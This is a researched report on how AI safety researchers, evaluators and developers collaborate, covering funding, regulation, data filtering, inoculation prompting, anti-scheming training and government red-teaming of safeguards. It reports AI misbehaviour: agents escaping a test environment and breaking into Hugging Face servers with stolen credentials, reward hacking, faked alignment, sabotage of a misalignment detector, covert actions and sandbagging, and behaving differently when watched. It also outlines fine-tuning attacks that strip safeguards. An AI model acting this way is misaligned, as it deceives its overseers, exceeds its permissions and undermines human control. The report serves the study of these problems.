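# Collaboration and division between AI safety researchers and AI developers

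## Who are the safety researchers and the developers, and how are they connected?

AI safety researchers study how advanced AI systems could do serious harm and what would prevent it. AI developers are the companies that train those systems, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Many safety researchers work outside these companies, at nonprofits, universities, government institutes or testing firms. They often cannot change the systems whose dangers they study. The developers can, but they are competing with one another to sell those systems.

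*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the top developers have "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models". But a developer that slows down alone falls behind those that don't. Coxon, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and has since left, told The Wall Street Journal that the work there is sincere but hard to protect while competitors are moving ahead, according to the website The State of AI.

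### Developers, safety researchers and safeguards

An AI developer is a company that trains advanced general-purpose models itself, rather than only building products on someone else's. A safety researcher is anyone whose main work is finding or reducing the dangers of AI systems, whether they work at a university, at a developer such as Anthropic, or elsewhere. An outside researcher is a safety researcher who doesn't work for the developer of the system in question, so someone on Google DeepMind's safety team is an outside researcher with respect to OpenAI's models.

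A safeguard is a measure that makes a harmful outcome less likely. To reduce the risk that someone uses a chatbot to learn how to make a dangerous virus, for example, the developer can leave laboratory protocols for such work out of the training data, the text from which the model learns. It can also teach the model to decline such requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. After deployment, when customers are using the model, a second program can scan conversations and cut off those about growing pathogens. The company can also commit to not selling any model until specialists have tested how much it would help a novice make a biological weapon.

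Developers began to publish procedures of this kind in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) gives an overview of them. It was published by METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. As of December 2025, twelve developers had published a policy. All twelve policies included safeguards on deployed models. Nine stated conditions under which the company would hold back a release, and eight stated conditions under which it would stop developing a model. These policies are promises that a company may not keep.

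The stage at which a safeguard acts matters more than it used to, because AI can cause harm before its release, when a filter on the public chatbot can't prevent it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, as saying that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". That same month, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. According to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents were looking for information they needed for a task.

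Outside researchers can invent and publish safeguards for any of these stages, but they need the developer's consent to install one in a model that runs only on the developer's servers.

### Four positions a safety researcher can hold

What safety researchers can see, and what they can say about it afterwards, depends a good deal on which of roughly four kinds of job they have.

Safety researchers employed by a developer are the closest to its systems. Jan Leike, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), is employed by Anthropic and previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. The developer also pays these researchers' salaries and can dismiss them. Chan reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said they were dismissed for putting safety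 ahead of its corporate interests.

Contracted evaluators work for outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims on agreed terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists three forms of this work: independent tests in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, reviews of the company's own testing methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on real tasks from their field. Apollo Research, one such organisation, assessed OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 for strategic deception, sabotage and "in-context scheming", the covert pursuit of a goal that the model has picked up from its instructions or surroundings (*Scheming research*). Apollo compared the model with its predecessors and with pre-release checkpoints, which are versions saved during training. In November 2026 OpenAI went further and announced that staff of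 four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers found the programme much narrower than the company had promised.

Who pays for contracted work varies. In ordinary commercial work, the client pays. The defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, for instance, evaluates AI systems for clients, as Curi noted. Other evaluators work by agreement with a developer but refuse its money, so someone else has to cover their costs, which can be high. One evaluator told Axios that, to test responsibly how well a model exploits unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market. Information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices.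 When he raised this with a developer, the company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

Governments employ a smaller number of testers. The best known work at the UK's AI Security Institute and at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a nonprofit's index of how developers handle safety, reports that in September 2025 the British institute received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model and examined it for signs of misalignment, such as a drive to preserve itself or an awareness that someone was testing it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it gave early checkpoints of its model o3 to testers that included the British and American institutes. Working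 for a government does not by itself give testers access to a company's models. In the United States the arrangement was still voluntary in September 2026, and the White House preferred that the industry find ways to police itself.

The remaining safety researchers work independently of developers, at universities or nonprofits. Academics rely on university salaries and research grants, while nonprofits rely mostly on donations. One such nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, does research and advocacy. In 2023 it published a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which the heads of major developers signed alongside hundreds of professors.

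METR is another, and it is unusually open about its funding. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Its first institutional-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the money was for methods of assessing whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents, and for helping companies and governments run the tests. METR also receives money from the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies, but they give it large amounts of free model use, which has value and which a developer could presumably withdraw.

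Refusing developers' money makes it harder for METR to pay for the staff it needs. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an older forum post, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explained that METR has to judge increasingly intricate arguments about how developers train their models. It needs people whom the developers would also like to hire, and their salaries were rising very fast. At the time, METR was open to donations from individual employees of developers, except senior decision-makers, as long as the donations made up less than half of its budget. It now turns down any donation made or directed by developers' employees.

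METR is hard to place in just one of the four positions. It is a nonprofit, it does much of its testing under agreements with developers, and its donors include a government institute. The positions describe jobs better than organisations, and they describe individual people least well because people move between them.

### How the groups became entangled

In 2022, Scott Alexander wrote on the blog Astral Codex Ten that AI safety works as if oil companies and environmental campaigners all belonged to one "fossil fuel community", went to the same parties and now and then swapped jobs. This closeness, which can look odd to newcomers, arose largely because people who worried about advanced AI helped to found the companies that now build it.

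Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in Britain in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and Hassabis has said he always imagined that as developers got close to building one, they might do best to pause and analyse the system in minute detail. Alexander suggested, labelling it speculation, that DeepMind hoped to gather the best researchers in one place under cautious leaders so that nobody would have to race.

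If that was the plan, the founding of OpenAI in 2015 disrupted it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI as a nonprofit. In their founding statement, they emphasized how much damage human-level AI could do if people built or used it wrongly, and the press described the organization as an attempt to stop AI from destroying the world. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander points out that adding a second well-funded laboratory probably started the race that people had feared, and he admits that he had not fully worked out what the founders were thinking.

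Several OpenAI employees left after disagreements over safety and founded Anthropic in January 2021. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, and his sister Daniela Amodei, its vice president of safety and policy. Much of Anthropic's early money came from the same circles as the safety researchers. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of the $580 million it raised in 2022 came from effective altruists, whose movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and rationalists, a neighbouring community with a long interest in the dangers of AI. Anthropic finished training the first version of its model Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023, partly to avoid setting off a race. In November 2026 the company sold shares to the public in the largest such offering on record, and its directors must now weigh the interests of those shareholders against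 the public benefit named in its charter.

The pattern continued in June 2024, when Ilya Sutskever, who had been OpenAI's chief scientist until shortly before, co-founded another developer, Safe Superintelligence.

METR also traces back to OpenAI, where Paul Christiano led alignment research from 2017 to 2021. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit where Barnes ran a small project that tested whether new models had dangerous abilities. An early version of the project's website, now kept by METR, lists two advisers, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. In December 2023 the project left ARC to become a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Its partners in that period were Anthropic and OpenAI. METR had already influenced both companies' safety policies, since the policies that twelve developers now publish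 stem from an idea it proposed in 2023.

### The line runs through companies as well as between them

Christiano's later career shows how hard it is to place a person on one side. After ARC, he worked on testing advanced models for the US government, at CAISI and its predecessor. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the committee that oversees safety and security across the company. He kept his government post, but the foundation said that in that role he would stay out of all model evaluations and everything to do with OpenAI.

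Critics regard ties like these as a conflict of interest. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the top developers. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in gave them an example, because one of its lead investigators is married to Christiano. METR answered that Christiano joined its board after the investigation had ended and that it takes no funding from developers. People in the field add that the field has always been small, and that someone who has worked at a developer is well placed to judge what its models can do. Both the criticism and the defense seem right, since the experience that makes an evaluator competent tends to come with former colleagues. METR's reply is relevant, but it does not remove the personal ties.

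Inside a developer, some people work to make the next model more capable and others look for what is wrong with it. Their work can be hard to tell apart. The standard example is RLHF, which alignment researchers did much to develop and which also made chatbots far more useful to customers. The two groups can want opposite things when a test result arrives shortly before a launch. Developers also differ from one another. Anthropic was founded because people at OpenAI could not agree about safety, and of the twelve companies with published policies, four had stated no conditions for halting a model's development.

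This leaves three questions. Can outsiders act at all, either by putting safeguards in place themselves or by getting a developer to do it? Are safety researchers and developers becoming separate communities, with different friends, employers and beliefs? And when the two do work together, what determines whether they produce a safeguard the company comes to rely on or a report nobody uses? Answering one question does not settle the others. Two groups can distrust each other and still cooperate under a well-drafted contract, as companies and their auditors often do. A researcher on excellent terms with half of a developer's staff may still have no way to see the model before it ships.

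## Which safeguards can outside researchers put in place themselves?

Suppose a university researcher fears that a chatbot could help a novice make a biological weapon, and wants developers to filter the relevant biology out of their training data. To turn that idea into a working safeguard, someone has to identify the danger, devise a method, test it on a realistic model, build it into training, check that it works and maintain it. The researcher can take the early steps alone, but needs the developers' help with the later ones.

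### From an idea to a safeguard in use

Outside researchers can identify the danger using expertise and public literature, without anyone's permission. For example, subject specialists have written WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test covering virology and laboratory techniques that are harmless to ask about but close to what a weapon maker would need to know. At this stage, outsiders mostly lack information about how people misuse a model in practice, because the developer holds the records of its customers' conversations.

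Anyone can also devise a method for filtering training data. A crude filter drops every document that contains certain keywords, while a more careful one passes the doubtful documents to a small AI model trained to tell dangerous texts from ordinary biology. Deciding how much to remove is harder. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, points out that the texts on pathogens that could help an attacker also help a model assist with vaccine research. An outsider can propose a trade-off, but the developer would have to sell the less useful product.

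Outside researchers are more limited when they need to test a data filter on a realistic model. Filtering happens before training, so a fair test requires training one model with the filter and another without it. Outsiders can sometimes afford this for small models but not for models like the ones leading developers sell, and results from small models may not carry over to those. The Forum warns that a model can combine harmless pieces of information into dangerous help even after a filter has removed the openly dangerous texts, and a more capable model would presumably be better at this.

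Safeguards that act after training, such as a filter that scans conversations, are easier to test because researchers can attach them to an existing model. Limited access can still hinder this testing. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) notes that some commercial services do not return the probability scores researchers need to compute standard measures of a filter's accuracy.

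The next step is building the filter into training, which outside researchers can't do themselves because only the developer chooses the training data and starts the training run. A researcher who offers a good filter after training also has to wait for the next model. Some methods make a finished model "unlearn" a subject, but according to the Forum, people may be able to reverse them with fairly modest effort.

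Outside researchers can check the results of data filtering only as far as the developer allows. If a finished chatbot refuses to answer a question about dangerous viruses, they can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or has only learned to decline. To find out, they need a version without the refusal training, and ideally a record of what the filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) observed that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content out of their training data, but that none had given precise details of what they filtered, how much they filtered, how they did it, or how they judged the result.

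The developer also has to maintain the filter by running it again for each new model, updating it as the science changes, and responding when users find ways around it. The developer can drop the filter from the next model, and outsiders might not notice.

| Step | What it takes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the danger | Expertise, public literature | Anyone |
| Devise a method | Published research | Anyone |
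| Test it on a realistic model | A training run with the filter and one without | Outsiders for small models, the developer for its own |
| Build it in | Control of the training data and the training run | The developer |
| Check that it works | The finished model, a version without refusals, records of the filtering | The developer sets how much outsiders can see |
| Maintain it | Access to every new model and to reports of misuse | The developer |

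This is why so much outside safety work consists of recommendations. *What AI companies should do*, by the watchdog AI Lab Watch, is a typical example. It lists actions for developers, such as protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, monitoring the AI systems they use internally, and showing risk assessments to auditors before a release. Almost every item is something only a company can do.

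Outsiders can put some safeguards around a closed model without asking its developer. A business that builds a product on the model can add its own content filter. François and colleagues also mention PAPILLON, an open tool that uses a model on the user's side to rewrite queries so that private data never reaches the closed model. These measures protect the people who choose to use them, but someone who wants help with a weapon can avoid them by going to the closed model directly.

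### Building the safeguard into an open-weight model

Outsiders have more freedom with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They can publish a modified version of such a model, or one they trained themselves. But anyone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. A user who runs it on their own computer can leave out the program that scans conversations. Refusals are nearly as easy to remove by fine-tuning, which is brief further training on chosen examples. When O'Brien and colleagues began their work, attackers could consistently undo the existing defences within a few hundred fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the parameters.

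Researchers mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit that publishes its models and data, and the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether a model resists tampering better if it never learned the dangerous material. They didn't need any developer's agreement because they trained their own models from scratch. They trained several, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). That is small by commercial standards but still expensive. The filtering alone took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, and the cloud company CoreWeave donated chips for developing the filters.

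The filter worked in two stages. The team used an existing language model to extract a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of those screened, went straight into the training data. The rest could go on to a second stage, where a small classifier estimated how likely each was to contain unsafe content. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

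The researchers compared a strict and a mild version of the filter. In the main phase of training, both versions dropped every document that the keyword list had flagged, 8.42% of the total. In a shorter final phase, which used more specialised text, the strict version again dropped every flagged document, 9.36% of the total. The mild version kept the flagged documents that the classifier judged harmless, and dropped 4.96%.

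The team measured dangerous knowledge with a repaired version of WMDP-Bio. The test offers four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25%, but the researchers found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and scored lower than the unfiltered model on the repaired multiple-choice version. On the multiple-choice version, the knowledge was suppressed somewhat more by circuit breaking, a rival method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics. The filtered models showed no loss of ability unrelated to biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

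The researchers attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of the risky biology for up to 10,000 steps. The models still resisted, and did so more than ten times as long as models with earlier defences. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working after further training on harmless encyclopedia text, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of the risky biology than before. Companies routinely fine-tune open models on their own documents, so they could disable a safeguard without meaning to.

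O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well, so a model with a search tool could look up what it had not learned. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

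An attack of ten thousand steps is also fairly short. It took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can run it can probably run a longer one. The researchers reply that good training material may be the real bottleneck, since the WMDP tests and datasets cost over $200,000 to make. That is plausible for an amateur, but a well-funded group could pay that much, and the researchers concede that nobody understands well how much effort assembling truly dangerous data takes.

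Filtering training data also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and found that this sometimes made models easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up a general tendency from almost any text, while precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents. If so, filtering could reduce the risk from biological weapons but do very little to stop a model from deceiving its developer. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching filtered models false biology, but this brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

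The models handled only text, had not been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other open models of their size. A multiple-choice test measures knowledge of facts, which is only part of what it takes to make a weapon.

Even a perfect filter would protect only the models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code, but developers don't have to use the method. An attacker will pick the most capable model that still contains the dangerous biology, and nobody can recall the unfiltered models already on thousands of hard drives. Filtering would reduce the danger much only if every organisation that trains a sufficiently capable open-weight model did it. Some developers do act on their own. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese developer Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. With *Deep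 Ignorance*, outside researchers contributed a working example, a cost estimate and free code, which make it harder for a developer to call filtering impractical.

### What the law obliges developers to do

A law can bind developers who would not act voluntarily. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required the companies behind the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including loss of human control and help with biological weapons. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for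 GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The details are in a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, Alibaba and Moonshot, which have all released open-weight models, are not on the list. They must still comply with the Act if they offer such models in Europe, but they have to show their compliance some other way.

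The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators before releasing a model and to give them adequate access, information and time. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests. After the release, the company must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

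Neither duty applies if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. A company can also go ahead without a pre-release evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, although it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty. Such searches could fail fairly often, since the Frontier Model Forum (2025) reported that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments of this kind.

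The Code leaves the most important decisions to the developer. Each company defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, though it has to justify them to the AI Office. It then chooses "appropriate" safeguards. The Code's examples include filtering the training data, monitoring conversations and training the model to refuse, but a developer can comply without filtering the data.

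California's SB 53, enacted in late 2025 and in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. The law firm Cooley (2026) notes that neither California's law nor New York's similar one requires an independent audit. Outside researchers can read what companies publish and point out when a company seems to be breaking its commitments, but they have no right to inspect the company itself.

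The Illinois General Assembly went further with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply. A developer counts as large if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Smaller companies that train such models have lighter duties: they must publish a basic report with each new model, report serious safety incidents to the state, and not punish whistleblowers. The Act doesn't cover models trained with less computing power, however capable they are.

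The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The developer has to publish a copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, but can remove trade secrets and information whose release would threaten security. Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework, and the penalty is up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

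These sums are tiny for such large companies, so publicity from a bad audit may matter more than the fine. The Act could also have effects well outside Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois together amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models across the country.

The audit's main weakness is that it measures a developer against a framework the developer wrote. The Act requires the framework to describe how the developer sets its danger thresholds and applies safeguards, but does not specify what the thresholds or safeguards should be. For example, an auditor can check whether a developer filtered dangerous biology out of its training data only if the developer promised to do so in its framework.

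### How much power the two routes give outsiders

Outsiders can do more than advise. EleutherAI and its partners built a safeguard, tested it and released it without asking a developer. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, and most of the leading Western developers then signed it. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois will be able to report that a company broke its promises, and the company will have to publish the report.

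For the most capable closed models, though, the claim is still nearly true. The open-weight route covers only models that outsiders train or modify, and the legal route mostly gives them a right to inspect. Even that right takes enough people to exercise. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the EU's evaluation unit, whereas the experts who led work on the safety chapter had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

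More staff would not settle who sets the standard for testing. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Lena, 2026) argues that developers still make crucial decisions, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, without having to disclose that these were choices. Lena wants a public list of such choices so that regulators can compare companies, but would still let developers make them. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies, which would give officials a closer view. The AI Office can already order corrective measures, so in principle it could force a company to fix a serious problem. Outside researchers don't have that power, so a researcher with a better filter still has to persuade either the regulator or the developer to use the filter.

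## When have developers adopted safety work done with outsiders?

A developer has adopted a safety method only when it uses the method in a model or procedure it relies on. Praising the method, citing it or helping to pay for research on it is not enough. The best evidence of adoption is the developer's own statement, ideally in a system card, the document companies publish with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. The time between a method's publication and its use also helps show whether the developer got the idea from that work, since a company that takes it up several years later may have got it from somewhere else.

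It is harder to show that the outsiders made a difference. If a developer's own staff were about to invent the same method, its use in the next model is weak evidence that working with outsiders helped. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so the evidence is circumstantial, such as whether the developer already had the idea or whether the outsiders found something its staff had missed.

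### Inoculation prompting

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards the results. A model asked to write a function that sorts any list may score just as well by writing one that returns the right answer for the one list in the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. A better grader would help, but good graders are expensive and hard to build.

In October 2025 two groups published an easier and rather odd remedy, which both call inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behaviour, and leaves it out once the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this on coding problems whose sample solutions all cheated, adding sentences such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the prompts. They argue that if the instruction already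 makes the model cheat, training has little left to change, so the model doesn't pick up cheating as a general habit. It still learns useful skills from the examples, such as writing valid Python.

The team trained a small open-weight model, Qwen 2 7B, only on cheating solutions. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote correct code more often than before the training. Instructions unrelated to cheating did much worse. The method also reduced flattery in a maths task and rudeness in replies to online posts. The wording could matter a great deal. In the maths task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

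Another paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, can make it hostile to people in unrelated conversations. The researchers put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples. The model still learned to write insecure code, but almost all of the wider hostility disappeared. The same sentence worked on a dataset that only expressed odd tastes in music and art. Training on that dataset also makes models hostile, and nobody fully understands why.

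The researchers in this second group came from the Center on Long-Term Risk (a nonprofit), University College London, McGill University and the UK's AI Security Institute, and none worked at Anthropic. They ran their main experiments on OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1, using the company's fine-tuning service for customers. Outsiders can therefore test training methods on a closed model if the methods only change the examples used in fine-tuning.

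In November 2025, Anthropic said it already used the method in training Claude, as a backstop for cheating that its other checks missed. It also reported a further experiment of its own, in which it gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it by reinforcement learning in real programming environments. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model learned to cheat, began to fake good behaviour, and sabotaged a tool for detecting misalignment that the researchers had asked it to help write. Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, as the method does, greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while strictly forbidding cheating increased it.

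That is good evidence of adoption, and the delay was a matter of weeks at most. The word "already" means Anthropic may even have started before either paper came out. It is much less clear whether Anthropic adopted the method because of outsiders' work. The first paper had eleven authors, including two Anthropic employees, and its two lead authors held Anthropic fellowships, so the company would have known about the method without Tan's group. According to *Inoculation prompting*, a forum post that announced both papers, the groups discovered each other too late to merge their projects, so they agreed on a joint release and a shared name, which Tan's group had proposed. The post also credits the original research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code did not become hostile if the prompts said the code was for teaching. So part of the idea was public before Anthropic's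 fellows tested it, and Tan's group supplied independent evidence that it worked on a competitor's model.

Wichers and colleagues note that the method requires the developer to know in advance which behaviour it wants to prevent, and that it sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The method could also work less well on well-trained models, because they refuse to misbehave on request, and instructions tend to protect better when they draw out more of the bad behaviour before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in several of its tests the instructions often failed to produce the bad behaviour, and that finding a stronger instruction required trying ten rewordings.

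Anthropic's researchers also write that the industry has no general solution to reward hacking. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew it could cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model attacked other organisations' computers to steal an answer key. The researchers recommend inoculation prompting alongside better environments and monitoring of the training.

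### Training models not to scheme

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a joint study of scheming, which is when a model hides its real goals. Full-blown scheming is hard to observe, so they measured "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. A model might lie about having finished a job or do badly on purpose in a test of its abilities.

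According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI led most of the model training and provided the infrastructure, while Apollo led the evaluations and analysis and built some of the training environments. During the project, Apollo also had limited access, which OpenAI's customers don't get, to the private reasoning that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models write before they answer. Without this access, Apollo could have seen that a model gave a wrong answer, but often not whether it did so on purpose.

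The researchers gave experimental versions of o3 and o4-mini a short set of principles and trained them to reason about these before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others tell the model to report violations and, when in doubt, to assume an action is forbidden. The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments that differed from those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

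The improvement is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because models can often tell that they are being tested. When the researchers deleted remarks to this effect from a model's reasoning, it took more covert actions, and when they inserted such remarks, it took fewer. The anti-scheming training also made the remarks more common, raising their rate from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they suspect a test. On a separate OpenAI test, built from conversations that resemble ordinary use of ChatGPT, the training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI says the two tests are not directly comparable and that it doesn't fully understand why the second improvement was smaller.

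In another experiment, the team trained o4-mini to secretly sabotage a later model, then applied the anti-scheming training. This suppressed most of the sabotage, but further probing still revealed some.

The study is weak evidence that OpenAI adopted the training method. The company described the method as early and applied it to special versions of its models, which does not show that a released model received the training. There is better evidence that OpenAI adopted the tests. It reported updated results in the system card for its next model, GPT-5, and included the scheming tests in a pilot in which developers evaluated each other's models. Apollo Research has continued to test new models for OpenAI. In July 2026 it reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with, and in November it became one of OpenAI's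 embedded assessors. Apollo also tested Meta's model Muse Spark for similar behaviour in May 2026.

OpenAI might well have studied deception without Apollo, since it was already trying to reduce deception in GPT-5. But Apollo had published on scheming before and built many of the tests, so without Apollo, OpenAI would probably have had fewer tests or had them later.

It can be hard to tell whether a developer changed a model because of an outsider's advice. For example, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and recommended that Anthropic not deploy it. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* later compared that version with the one Anthropic released. The released model schemed about half as often when it was given no goal, but its rate of scheming did not change significantly when the instructions pushed it strongly towards one. Apollo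 said it was still unsure whether its recommendation had been right or too cautious.

### Government testers and the safeguards of Claude and ChatGPT

The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, attack a developer's safeguards with its permission and tell it what they found. This work began with formal agreements in 2024, when NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, announced that it planned to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements.

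OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes UK AISI's work on the safeguards that stop people from using ChatGPT to develop biological weapons. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they repeated the process. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased safeguards, models with some of the protections removed, its internal rules on biological misuse, and the reasoning of the programs that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts so that bans wouldn't keep interrupting the tests.

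The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, the company changed parts of the product, corrected how it enforced some policies and retrained some of its monitoring programs. CAISI examined the security of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer on a user's behalf, and found two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. CAISI's team had at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, and changed its mind only after more analysis.

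Anthropic worked with the same two government institutes for about a year. The company says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it let them test several early versions of the programs that screen conversations with Claude. The testers could use models with levels of protection ranging from none to full, and the teams were in touch every day at critical moments. Anthropic patched several weaknesses. In one case it decided a patch would not be enough and redesigned the safeguards to address the whole class of problem.

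These are the clearest examples of outsiders changing a product, because the companies state what they changed, a fix could follow a finding within a day, and the testers had found flaws that remained after the companies' own work. OpenAI would have had safeguards without these testers, and it had arranged more than 5,000 hours of other testing for its biological safeguards. But it says outside experts help it notice problems it might otherwise miss, and the number of reports supports this.

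Nearly all of the public evidence comes from the participants, however. Both companies published their accounts on 12 September 2025. The AI Security Institute welcomed them in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and confirmed that it had received in-depth access. NIST cited both accounts as evidence of concrete improvements. OpenAI reports that the British testers considered its safeguards substantially stronger by the end. That is encouraging, but the institutes depend on the companies' goodwill for access, so they have a reason to be polite in public. Some of the flaws would also have been very hard for an attacker without that access to find, so it is hard to say how much harm the fixes prevented.

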